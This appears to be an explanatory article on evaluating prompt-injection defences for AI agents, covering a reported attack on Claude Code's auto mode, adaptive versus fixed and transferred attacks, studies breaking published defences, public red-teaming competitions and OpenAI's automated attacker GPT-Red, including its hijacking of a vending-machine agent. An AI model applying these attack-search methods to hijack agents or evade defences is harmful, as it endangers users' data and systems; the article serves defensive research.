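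Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. For four successes in five, the 95% interval is about 28% to 99.5%. If the true rate were 28%, four or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99.5%, four or fewer would be equally rare. For three in five, the interval is about 15% to 95%. These intervals leave 2.5% on each side, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Two-sided upper bounds for zero successes would therefore be slightly higher, at 0.5% for 720 trials and 5% for 72. Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

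Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between the two results. At a success rate of 4.2%, at least three successes in five runs would happen about seven times in 10,000. The results differ because Rehberger built his attack for auto mode, while the 72 scenarios came from a different source. His five runs measure how often the finished attack succeeds and don't measure the effort that went into finding it.

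Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him that the product was working as designed and closed the report as "Informative". In his paraphrase, Anthropic regards auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier", not a security guarantee. Crosley writes that Anthropic also sees operating-system isolation combined with control of outgoing network traffic as the real boundary, but The Next Web attributes that argument to Rehberger. According to Crosley, Rehberger found the response hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0% result. Crosley thought that the response and the result were compatible, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

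### From "no attack succeeded" to "the system is secure"

Written out in full, the inference that some readers drew from the zero has these steps:

1. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded.
2. The scoring would have registered a success if there had been one.
3. So attacks drawn in the same way as the tested ones rarely succeed, at most about 4% of the time.
4. The attacks that real attackers use are drawn in the same way as the tested ones. **(This step fails.)**
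5. So real attacks rarely succeed.
6. A system on which attacks rarely succeed is secure.
7. So the system is secure.

The published result supports the first three steps fairly well, provided that the scenarios are independent of each other. The inference fails when it moves from the tested attacks to real ones. Surgeons can often reasonably generalise in this way because next year's patients will resemble this year's. Attackers, however, can adapt to the defence. Someone who finds that a familiar attack fails can look for another, then use the one that works as often as the product allows.

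CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, reached a similar conclusion from its experiments on agent hijacking. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, can reveal other weaknesses even when a new system withstands known attacks.

A larger sample would not show that the result holds for real attacks. If 7,200 scenarios from the same source produced no successful attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would fall to about 0.04%, but it would still apply only to attacks from that source. Even if the tested attacks perfectly matched the real ones, a low success rate would be doubtful evidence of security, since an attacker may get thousands of tries and one stolen password may be enough.

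"No attack can succeed" is a claim about every possible attack, so one real success refutes it. Rehberger's result therefore refutes it despite the small sample, and a single success in five would have been enough. Each independent failed attack lowers the upper bound on the success rate a little, but no number of failures brings it to zero.

*Missing data as data* describes a situation in which finding no cases comes close to proving that there are none. If 99% of a city's residents truthfully report that they had no burglary, there can't be many burglaries left to find. That works because the city has a fixed number of residents and the survey reached nearly all of them. Tests of a prompt-injection defence can't reach similar coverage, because nobody has a list of all possible injections and an attacker can always write another.

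However, one successful attack refutes only the claims that cover it. In an update to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that Rehberger's attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. By that definition, the attack doesn't show whether auto mode stops every indirect prompt injection. It does refute the broader claim that Claude Code in auto mode can safely handle whatever a hostile website provides, which is the claim that matters to a user whose computer has just run an attacker's code.

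### What the zero is still worth

Zero successful attacks is still a good result. Unlike most security tests, this one was held out from the developer, so Anthropic could not have reached zero by patching the 72 scenarios one by one. The attacks also worked on another leading product, GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review, with a success rate of 5.83%. Even if each scenario counts as a single trial, a system with that attack success rate would have only about a 1.3% chance of recording no successful attacks in 72 trials. The gap between the two products on these attacks is therefore probably real, although part of it comes from the models rather than from auto mode.

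There is also a statistical case against treating the upper bound as the main finding. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A worst-case figure chosen for caution can mislead people who base further decisions on it, so analysts should combine the zero with whatever else they know. Bayesian statistics represents that knowledge as a prior, a judgement about the likely rates made before the test. Priors meant to express no knowledge can give quite different answers after a zero. With 72 independent trials, the average estimated success rate is 1.4% under the uniform prior and 0.7% under the Jeffreys prior, both of which are common choices.

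Without safeguards, the same models were hijacked in only about one attempt in a thousand, and adding a scanner and a classifier is unlikely to have made them easier to hijack. The estimated success rate for attacks of this kind should therefore be well below 4.2%, and probably below 0.42%. Developers choosing between agents have reason to consider a rate this low.

The judgement should also draw on what is known about other attacks. In Anthropic's own browser test, the attack success rate against unguarded Opus 5 was roughly forty times the average for unguarded Claude in the Trajectory Labs test. The ratio is only a rough guide because the tasks and scoring differed, but it suggests that the 72 scenarios were fairly easy for the newest Claude models to resist. Since August, a realistic prior also has to account for at least one targeted attack that succeeds more than half the time.

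The zero result shows that the newer models resist these attacks, but without Opus 4.7's attack success rate in auto mode, it doesn't show how much they improved on that model. If the attacks often succeeded against Opus 4.7, the improvement on known attacks would be large.

The result also applies only to Claude Code 2.1.205, the version Trajectory Labs tested. By 1 September Anthropic had released version 2.1.257. Crosley reports that this version stopped automatically approving three more categories of action unless the user's settings mark them as expected. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that this would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Someone would have to rerun his attack to find out, and rerun the 72 scenarios before applying the zero to the new version.

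## Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

Rehberger developed his attack against auto mode itself, while the attacks in the Trajectory Labs test came from work on an older model. How an attack is developed can matter more than the choice of defence. MetaSecAlign, a defence discussed below, had an attack success rate of 2% in one kind of test and 96% in the other.

Testers write down a fixed attack set before the test and don't change it in response to the defence. A transferred attack is developed against one system and then tried on another. An adaptive attack is developed against the defence under test, using knowledge of it or feedback from it.

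| Kind of attack | What the attacker knows about the defence under test | What the attacker observes while developing the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing that shapes the attack | Nothing from the defended system | The attacks supplied with AgentDojo |
| Transferred | Nothing that shapes the attack | How a different system responds | The Trajectory Labs scenarios |
| Adaptive | How it works, or nothing if there is feedback | Usually how the defended system responds to each try | Rehberger's attack on auto mode |

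The labels describe how an attack relates to a particular defence, so the same text can change category. An adaptive attack becomes a transferred one when someone tries it on another product, and it becomes part of a fixed set when testers save it and replay it unchanged.

### What the attacker knows and sees

Researchers define "adaptive" slightly differently. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every attacker knows the technical details of the defence, and calls an attack adaptive only if the attacker also observes the agent's behaviour and revises the text. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence has become fully public. Under the definition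 above, an attack that meets either condition is adaptive.

Adaptive attackers also differ in how much access they have to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels. With full access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each change to the input affects the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and the probability it gave to each possible word. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text or action.

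Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a report from Google DeepMind, consider the two lower levels realistic for an attack on Gemini. Their attacker doesn't know in advance what private data the agent will hold, and therefore invents N practice conversations with made-up private data and looks for a single text x that works on as many of them as possible:

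maximise (1/N) × [s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + s_N(x)]

Here sᵢ(x) is 1 if the text x makes the agent send out the private data in conversation i, and 0 otherwise. The testers then measure the success rate on conversations not used in the search. Without this step, the attack might work only on the conversations used to find it, and the published rate would be too high.

Transferred attacks are stronger than fixed ones and weaker than adaptive ones, and how strong they are depends on which model they come from. In Gray Swan's public competition, CAISI found that attacks that had worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. If Opus 4.7 is less robust than the newer models that Trajectory Labs tested, attacks transferred from it to those models would tend to fail.

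### Why a low rate on a fixed set is not a ceiling

The argument for adaptive testing assumes that real attackers respond to defences. Rehberger did so within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default. Cryptographers have long made the same assumption, and Nasr and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design. Not every attacker adapts. Someone who puts the same hidden text on a thousand websites may never check which products resist it. But adaptive testing is still justified if some attackers adapt and can do enough harm.

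Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers often test new defences on fixed, published sets of attacks, which worked on some older model when they were published. Developers can read these sets too, and many use them as training examples.

The argument also assumes that a defence can stop the recorded attacks without stopping new ones that have the same goal. He et al. suggest this happens because most defences judge whether text looks or behaves like a known injection, but don't check whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. The attacker controls the text and can reword it while keeping the same goal.

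Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily solve this. In one study, He and colleagues used an automated attacker to generate extra training examples for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The attacker kept reusing two patterns that worked. After training, the average success rate of five unseen families of fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the rate for one of the five rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive attack still succeeded in 40% of the cases tested.

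The conclusion can be written as an inequality. Let r(a) be the chance that attack a succeeds against the defended system, and let S be the fixed set:

average of r over S ≤ highest r in S ≤ highest r over all possible attacks

A test with a fixed set S estimates the quantity on the left. An attacker free to pick any attack, including those in S, can in principle reach the quantity on the right. Apart from sampling error, the success rate on the fixed set is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve, and it gives no upper bound.

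This argument shows only that the gap between the two rates could be large. Experiments are needed to measure its size in practice.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work from four categories: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search, and attacks by people. Success rates passed 90% for most defences. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited a weakness in the scoring.

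Two of the defences change the wording of the prompt, by marking untrusted text or by repeating the user's request. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates against them were as low as 1%, but an automated search raised the rate above 95% for both. On the same benchmark, the success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The search also exceeded 90% against three of the four input detectors and reached 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. For the detectors, the testers helped the search by giving it each one's confidence score, which an outside attacker may not see.

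Attacks on MELON show the separate effects of feedback and knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from planted text, so MELON flags it. The search reached a 76% success rate with feedback alone and 95% with full knowledge of MELON's design.

Nasr and colleagues aimed to show that the usual evaluations give misleading results, and their high success rates against 12 different defences are good evidence of that. They did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break. They tested each one with the benchmark its own developers had used, so the rates are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". For example, attack success rates of 71% for PIGuard and 76% for MELON don't show that PIGuard is the better defence. Two of the 12, RPO and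 Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. For StruQ, success meant getting the model to produce a set phrase, which is very different from getting it to steal a file.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao et al., 2025) reported that existing defences did worse than their developers had claimed. It recommended testing defences against both existing and adaptive attacks, and checking that the model keeps its general abilities.

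### Separating adaptation from raw strength

The success rate for adaptive attacks may be high because the attacker found a way around the defence, or because the attacker used a stronger method that would also have worked better against an undefended system. Zhan and colleagues' experiments help to separate these causes.

"Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents" tested eight defences on 100 scenarios from InjecAgent, a benchmark of agents that use tools. The agents ran on two small models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and only six of the defences were suitable for Llama3-8B. The attacker had full access to the agent and the defence, and used gradient-based optimisation. Attack success rates were above 50% against every defence. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks, but when the attacker optimised against both the agent and the detector,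 it flagged only 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

However, the original attacks had succeeded in only 9% of scenarios against the Llama agent with no defence. An adaptive rate above 50% on that agent therefore reflects both a stronger attack and the defence's failure. For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They used gradient-based optimisation to develop attacks against the undefended agent and transferred them to the defended one, then repeated the optimisation with the defence in place.

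| Defence | Agent | Transferred from the undefended agent | Adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for unnatural-looking text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Filter for unnatural-looking text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording the incoming text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording the incoming text | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

The differences in the last two columns come mostly from adapting the attacks to the defence. A tester who had tried only the transferred attacks would have rated rewording as a successful defence for the Llama agent, with an attack success rate of 8%.

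Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers with less access or combinations of defences, which might have been stronger, and that they didn't measure how much legitimate work each defence prevented.

### From 11% to 81% on tasks the attackers had not used

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes a test in which people attacked an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model was much more robust than its predecessor against attacks that testers had tried before, and it ranked among the most resistant models in AgentDojo's results.

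CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's office workspace, then tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because the test tasks weren't used to develop the attacks, the 81% can't come from fitting the attack to particular requests. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about the setting.

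The comparison uses the best attack in each group against one model without added safeguards. As tairc notes, it doesn't provide a universal failure rate.

In a separate experiment, CAISI repeated attacks on five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Running a fixed set of attacks 25 times accounts for the model's randomness, but not for an attacker who adapts by writing new ones.

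### A smaller gap, measured side by side

He and colleagues compared seven defences on the same benchmark, AgentDojo, with five families of fixed attacks and six adaptive ones. The table gives the highest success rate of any attack against each defence on Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Highest rate, fixed attacks | Highest rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% |
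| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% |
| Marks around untrusted text | 45.7% | 52.5% |
| Average of the seven defences | 21.7% | 41.8% |

The average rises by 20.1 percentage points. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, it rises by 11.5.

The fixed and adaptive rates aren't directly comparable. The fixed rates cover 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so He and colleagues tried them on only 40. They chose cases where a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended model. Some of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases. The undefended model's rate (first row) also rises, by 11.3 points, which gives a rough idea of how much.

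It is better to compare each column of the table with its own first row. Against fixed attacks, the average defence cuts the highest success rate by about 53%, from 46.2% to 21.7%. Against adaptive attacks, it cuts the rate by about 27%, from 57.5% to 41.8%. By this measure, the defences lose about half of their benefit when the attacker adapts.

The ranking of the defences changes too. PIGuard is second best against fixed attacks but lets through half of the adaptive ones. Repeating the user's request looks mediocre against fixed attacks, but its attack success rate is hardly higher against adaptive ones. The adaptive test has only 40 cases, so one case changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points and small differences mean little, but PIGuard and repeating the request differ by nine cases.

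An adaptive rate also depends on who is attacking. Against PIGuard, Ma and colleagues' adapted attacks reached 28.0%, He and colleagues' reached 50.0%, and Nasr and colleagues' reached 71%. Against MetaSecAlign, He and colleagues' search reached 25.0% and Nasr and colleagues' reached 96%. The models and cases differed, so the figures don't measure each team's skill. But they show that an adaptive rate is a lower bound too, because a better attacker might reach a higher one.

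### Are these attackers realistic?

Most criminals don't have the resources that these tests assume. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and Zhan and colleagues gave theirs the parameters of both the agent and the detector, which no outsider has for Claude or ChatGPT.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, and that if they had limited the attacker, they could have mistaken a weak attack for a strong defence. They accept that some protections, such as encryption, are secure because breaking them takes too much computation. But they argue that a defence doesn't have that kind of security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

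There is also evidence from attackers with less access. The adaptive attackers in He and colleagues' tests saw only how the agent behaved, and the search against MELON reached 76% without information about the defence's design. The public competitions show that people can find attacks with limited feedback. An attacker may also spread the effort of finding an attack over many victims. Shi and colleagues are most concerned about attacks that someone can develop with few resources and then use on many users at once.

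The objection still holds when these numbers are used to forecast real attacks. A 96% success rate for a well-equipped attacker doesn't mean that 96% of real attacks will succeed, because that also depends on how many attackers are willing to make the effort.

### Are the models too small or too old?

Zhan et al. and He et al. used models with four to eight billion parameters, and CAISI tested a model that is now two years old. Newer models might not have the same weaknesses.

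*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on larger and more recent models. An automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, and only a filter in ordinary application code leaked nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, revealed every secret they had been given to protect, and Gemini and GPT-5.4 did so within ten rounds. The study only partly answers the objection, because leaking a secret in a reply is a different failure from a hijacked tool call. Rehberger's attack answers it more directly, since it hijacked a current agent.

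Greater capability alone doesn't make newer models secure. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are in some cases easier to attack, because they also follow instructions planted by an attacker.

But the gap isn't as large for every new model. Shade, an adaptive attacker that learns from its attempts, broke only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios against Opus 5 without safeguards. "Adaptive attacks succeed more than 90% of the time" is therefore a poor summary of the evidence for the best current models. The weaker claim that the adaptive rate can't be inferred from a low rate on a fixed set still holds.

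### Useful defences that can be broken

Nasr and colleagues call input detectors "useful—but limited" because they block some unsophisticated attacks, even though skilled attackers can bypass them. Shi and colleagues think that nobody can currently guarantee the worst-case behaviour of a large model, and that most defences can therefore only make an attack harder and more expensive. They recommend adversarial training (training on examples of attacks) as one layer of defence among several, and report that it made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its other abilities.

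This is a good reason to keep using imperfect defences, but it doesn't justify reporting them as though they had passed an adaptive test. "Blocks 99% of these known attacks" and "makes a successful attack take longer to find" are both useful claims, but they need different evidence. To support the second, testers have to run adaptive attacks and record the effort. He et al. did this for RETA, the defence they propose. Successful attacks on Qwen3-4B needed a median of 19 rounds against RETA, compared with 11 against MetaSecAlign, although a round means something different for each attack method.

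Fixed sets remain useful for the first kind of claim. They take few resources to run, and anyone can repeat them. They also suit regression testing, which checks that a new version hasn't lost protection the old one had. If a fixed attack succeeds, the tester has found a real weakness without needing an adaptive attacker.

### A search that found nothing

An adaptive test can also end with no successful attacks, a result that is hard to interpret. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) had to interpret such a result in *RAISED* when they tested a new defence in October.

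RAISED trains a model to respond to a tool result containing an injection as it would have responded to the clean version. On AgentDojo with Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, RAISED cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, while benign utility fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. Dhouib and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, using published software that optimises injections against a chosen target. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack never succeeded.

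They described the failed adaptive attack in an appendix and gave no success rate, although they could have reported zero. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to fixed attacks.

The way such a search learns explains their decision. The software uses reinforcement learning to train a model that writes attacks. The model writes a group of candidates, each candidate scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the model more likely to write candidates like those that scored above the group's average. As long as every candidate scores 0, none is above the average, so the model learns nothing and the attack does not adapt, however long it runs.

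This can easily happen even if the defence is weak. He and colleagues ran the same software with 80 tries per case. If each first guess has a 1% chance of success, all 80 will fail with probability 0.99^80, or about 45%. The search would then end without adapting to anything, even though an attack that nearly always works might exist.

Their results also show how often this software misses a known weakness. He and colleagues tested it against the undefended Qwen3-4B on 40 cases, which they had selected because a simple fixed attack had already worked in every one. The software succeeded in 10 of them (25%), so it failed in 30 cases where an attack was known to be possible. Another adaptive method succeeded in 23.

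A failed search for adaptive attacks is very weak evidence that a system resists them if the search often misses vulnerabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance before the test that the system is resistant, and that the search always fails on a resistant system and fails 75% of the time on a vulnerable one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of resistance after a failed search is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75), or about 57%. If the search missed only 5% of vulnerable systems, the probability would be about 95%.

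Evaluators can check a failed search by running it, with the same number of tries, on a comparable system that is known to be vulnerable. Running it on more cases wouldn't help much, because a search that can't get started on one case may fail on all of them for the same reason. The Trajectory Labs result included a check of this kind, since the same attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. For RAISED, the search failed on most combinations of model and defence, which suggests that the search was at least part of the problem.

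A reported adaptive rate of zero would have been especially misleading here because a similar defence, MetaSecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% before Nasr and colleagues ran the search that reached 96%. Dhouib and colleagues compare RAISED with SecAlign++, the training method behind MetaSecAlign, and fixed attacks on Gemma succeed at almost the same rate against both, 1.0% and 1.1%.

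## How hard the attackers tried: human competitions and automated attackers

The same model can look robust or weak depending on the attacker. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested several attackers against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, in AgentDojo scenarios. One standard attack text succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios. CtH, a model that other researchers had designed to write attacks, succeeded in 42.6% on its first attempt at each scenario and in 87.4% within 100 attempts.

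A low attack success rate can mean that the system is robust, or that the attackers were unskilled, had little time or had no reason to persist. To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know how many people attacked, how skilled they were, how long they worked, how many attempts they made, how much computing power they used and what they stood to gain.

The number of attempts does not fully measure how hard an attacker tried, because it leaves out training and the compute each attempt uses. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that CtH used at least 78 GPU-hours of training before its first attempt. A hundred attempts by AutoPI, their proposed attacker, can use less compute than ten by one of its rivals. They therefore made their main comparison of success rates at equal compute, with training included.

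*Render Before Reading* (2026) reports how much time and money its human attacks took. Seven experts spent 144 hours in total, at a cost of about $20,000, and submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 succeeded against at least one model. On average, that is about 22 minutes and $52 per successful attack, which a reader can compare with what such an attack might be worth to a criminal.

### Two public competitions

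Gray Swan has run the largest public tests. Its 2025 competition lasted from 8 March to 6 April. Dziemian and colleagues published the results of a later competition in March 2026, with co-authors from CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers.

| | 2025 competition | Competition published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Length | One month | Three weeks |
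| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, including 4 in a pilot |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the 2025 competition and 3.2% in the later one, but the similarity means little because the 2025 competition tested older models and allowed direct attacks, while the later one accepted only indirect attacks and usually required them to stay hidden from the user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives a rate of 12.7% for the 2025 competition because it counts user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%.

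Every model failed at least once in both competitions. In 2025, every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour the organisers set as a target.

The number of participants overstates how many people did most of the attacking. In the later competition, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios and on several models. Four of the groups each came from a single person, and the largest worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. If a few skilled people had not taken part, several models might have looked considerably safer.

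Timing can also affect measured attack success. OpenAI's o3 was added late to the 2025 competition, after participants had had time to practise, which may have inflated its attack success rate. In the later competition, successes against some models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and others reused it. A test that ended at 3,000 attempts would not have shown this increase.

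Otherwise, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts. The attackers showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked, so the final count depended partly on when the organisers closed the competition.

### Differences between models

The rates in the later competition ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini. The rates for the other models were 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

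Uneven effort probably doesn't explain this range. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between how many people attacked a model and its attack success rate.

A model's general capability doesn't explain much of the range either. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with 13 models a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 30% of the time. The 95% interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the sample is too small to rule out a stronger link. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

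Newer or larger models aren't reliably safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. A small model's rate may be low partly because it fails at the attacker's task, as weak models did in AgentDojo. Buyers can't infer a model's resistance from its capability scores or release date, so someone has to test each model.

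### Attacks transfer from robust models to weaker ones

Dziemian and colleagues replayed the competition's successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but only 1% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus 4.5.

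The 2025 competition showed the same pattern, and also that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's results, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks also work on other models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack able to overcome strong safety training exploits a weakness that most models share. Other explanations are possible. Participants could adapt what had worked on one model for use on another, which would inflate the transfer rates. The 44 attacks also come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone beat Opus 4.5, and every model may be weak in those scenarios.

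Whatever the cause, the choice of source model can decide the result of a transferred test. The same target, Opus 4.5, gets very different rates:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 itself | At least 50% |
| All 13 models together | 2.5% |

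The overall success rate of 2.5% mostly reflects the mix of attacks. Only 44 of the 2,679 replayed attacks came from Opus 4.5, but they account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes. A collection with more attacks from robust models would have produced a higher rate.

Testers should therefore use attacks that succeeded against the most robust model available, preferably one from the same developer as the target. A low success rate for attacks that beat a weak model is little evidence that the target is robust. Gray Swan, for example, selected and released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model in the competition, so testers should expect a success rate near zero on a similar closed model.

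This advice can't help much with the most robust system available, which needs an adaptive test because no stronger model exists to supply the attacks.

### GPT-Red and saturated tests

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so developers also build automated ones. Google DeepMind (2025) built one for Gemini because searching for weaknesses by hand was "slow and inefficient". Earlier automated attackers often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*. By December 2025, OpenAI was testing its browser agent with an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*).

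In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much stronger attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says it was built because human red teaming was hard to scale and the latest models had saturated the commonly used tests. A test is saturated when leading systems score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them or show whether a new version is better. OpenAI's latest model scored above 97% on several of its benchmarks for indirect injection.

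Gray Swan responds to saturation by repeating its competition with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacker GPT-Red at the same time as a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack succeeded, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. As each side improved, it gave the other harder problems to learn from. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount.

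To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used its own copy of the scenarios from Gray Swan's later competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without access to the target, and better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. GPT-Red did best, succeeding in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. It also beat GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of tries, so the number of tries alone doesn't explain its advantage.

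However, the 13% probably understates what people achieved. Gray Swan's collection includes 109 successful attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any one scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 scenarios, more than a third of the 37 in the main competition. Unless OpenAI used a different selection of scenarios, the 13% is more likely to be the average success rate of individual human attacks. Comparing GPT-Red with the best human attack in each scenario would be fairer.

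GPT-Red may also have had more information. The tool it uses to query a target can return feedback from automated judges and the probabilities the target gave to its words, while the contestants saw only the agent's response. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't always better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

GPT-Red has also succeeded against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This shows that attacks found in simulation can work on a live product, although a real attacker would rarely have such a close copy to practise on.

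OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The results for that model vary widely with the attacks:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from Gray Swan's later competition, replayed | 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red in the scenarios of the same competition | Below 4% |
| Difficult attacks and tasks that OpenAI kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |

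The first row is an example of saturation, since newer human attacks, in Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-Red's low success rates against GPT-5.6 are evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The Trajectory Labs attacks, which came from a different source, succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so criminals can't use it, which also means outsiders can't repeat these tests.

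### What share of possible attacks has anyone tried?

Coverage is the number of different kinds of attack a test includes. A system must resist all of them, because an attacker needs only one that works.

An attacker can have a high success rate and still cover the range of attack techniques poorly. Damianakis and Psounis used a published list of 34 techniques to classify the successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B. CtH broke about twice as many scenarios as the most thorough version of AutoPI, but its successful attacks used only 21 of the techniques, while AutoPI's used 31. More than 99% of CtH's successful attacks used the same technique. A developer who trained a model on CtH's attacks might leave it vulnerable to the other techniques.

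This comparison favours AutoPI, which uses the same list to generate its attacks, so Damianakis and Psounis also used a measure of how different the attack texts were that didn't rely on the list. AutoPI did best on the harder scenarios, but across all scenarios a rival matched or beat it.

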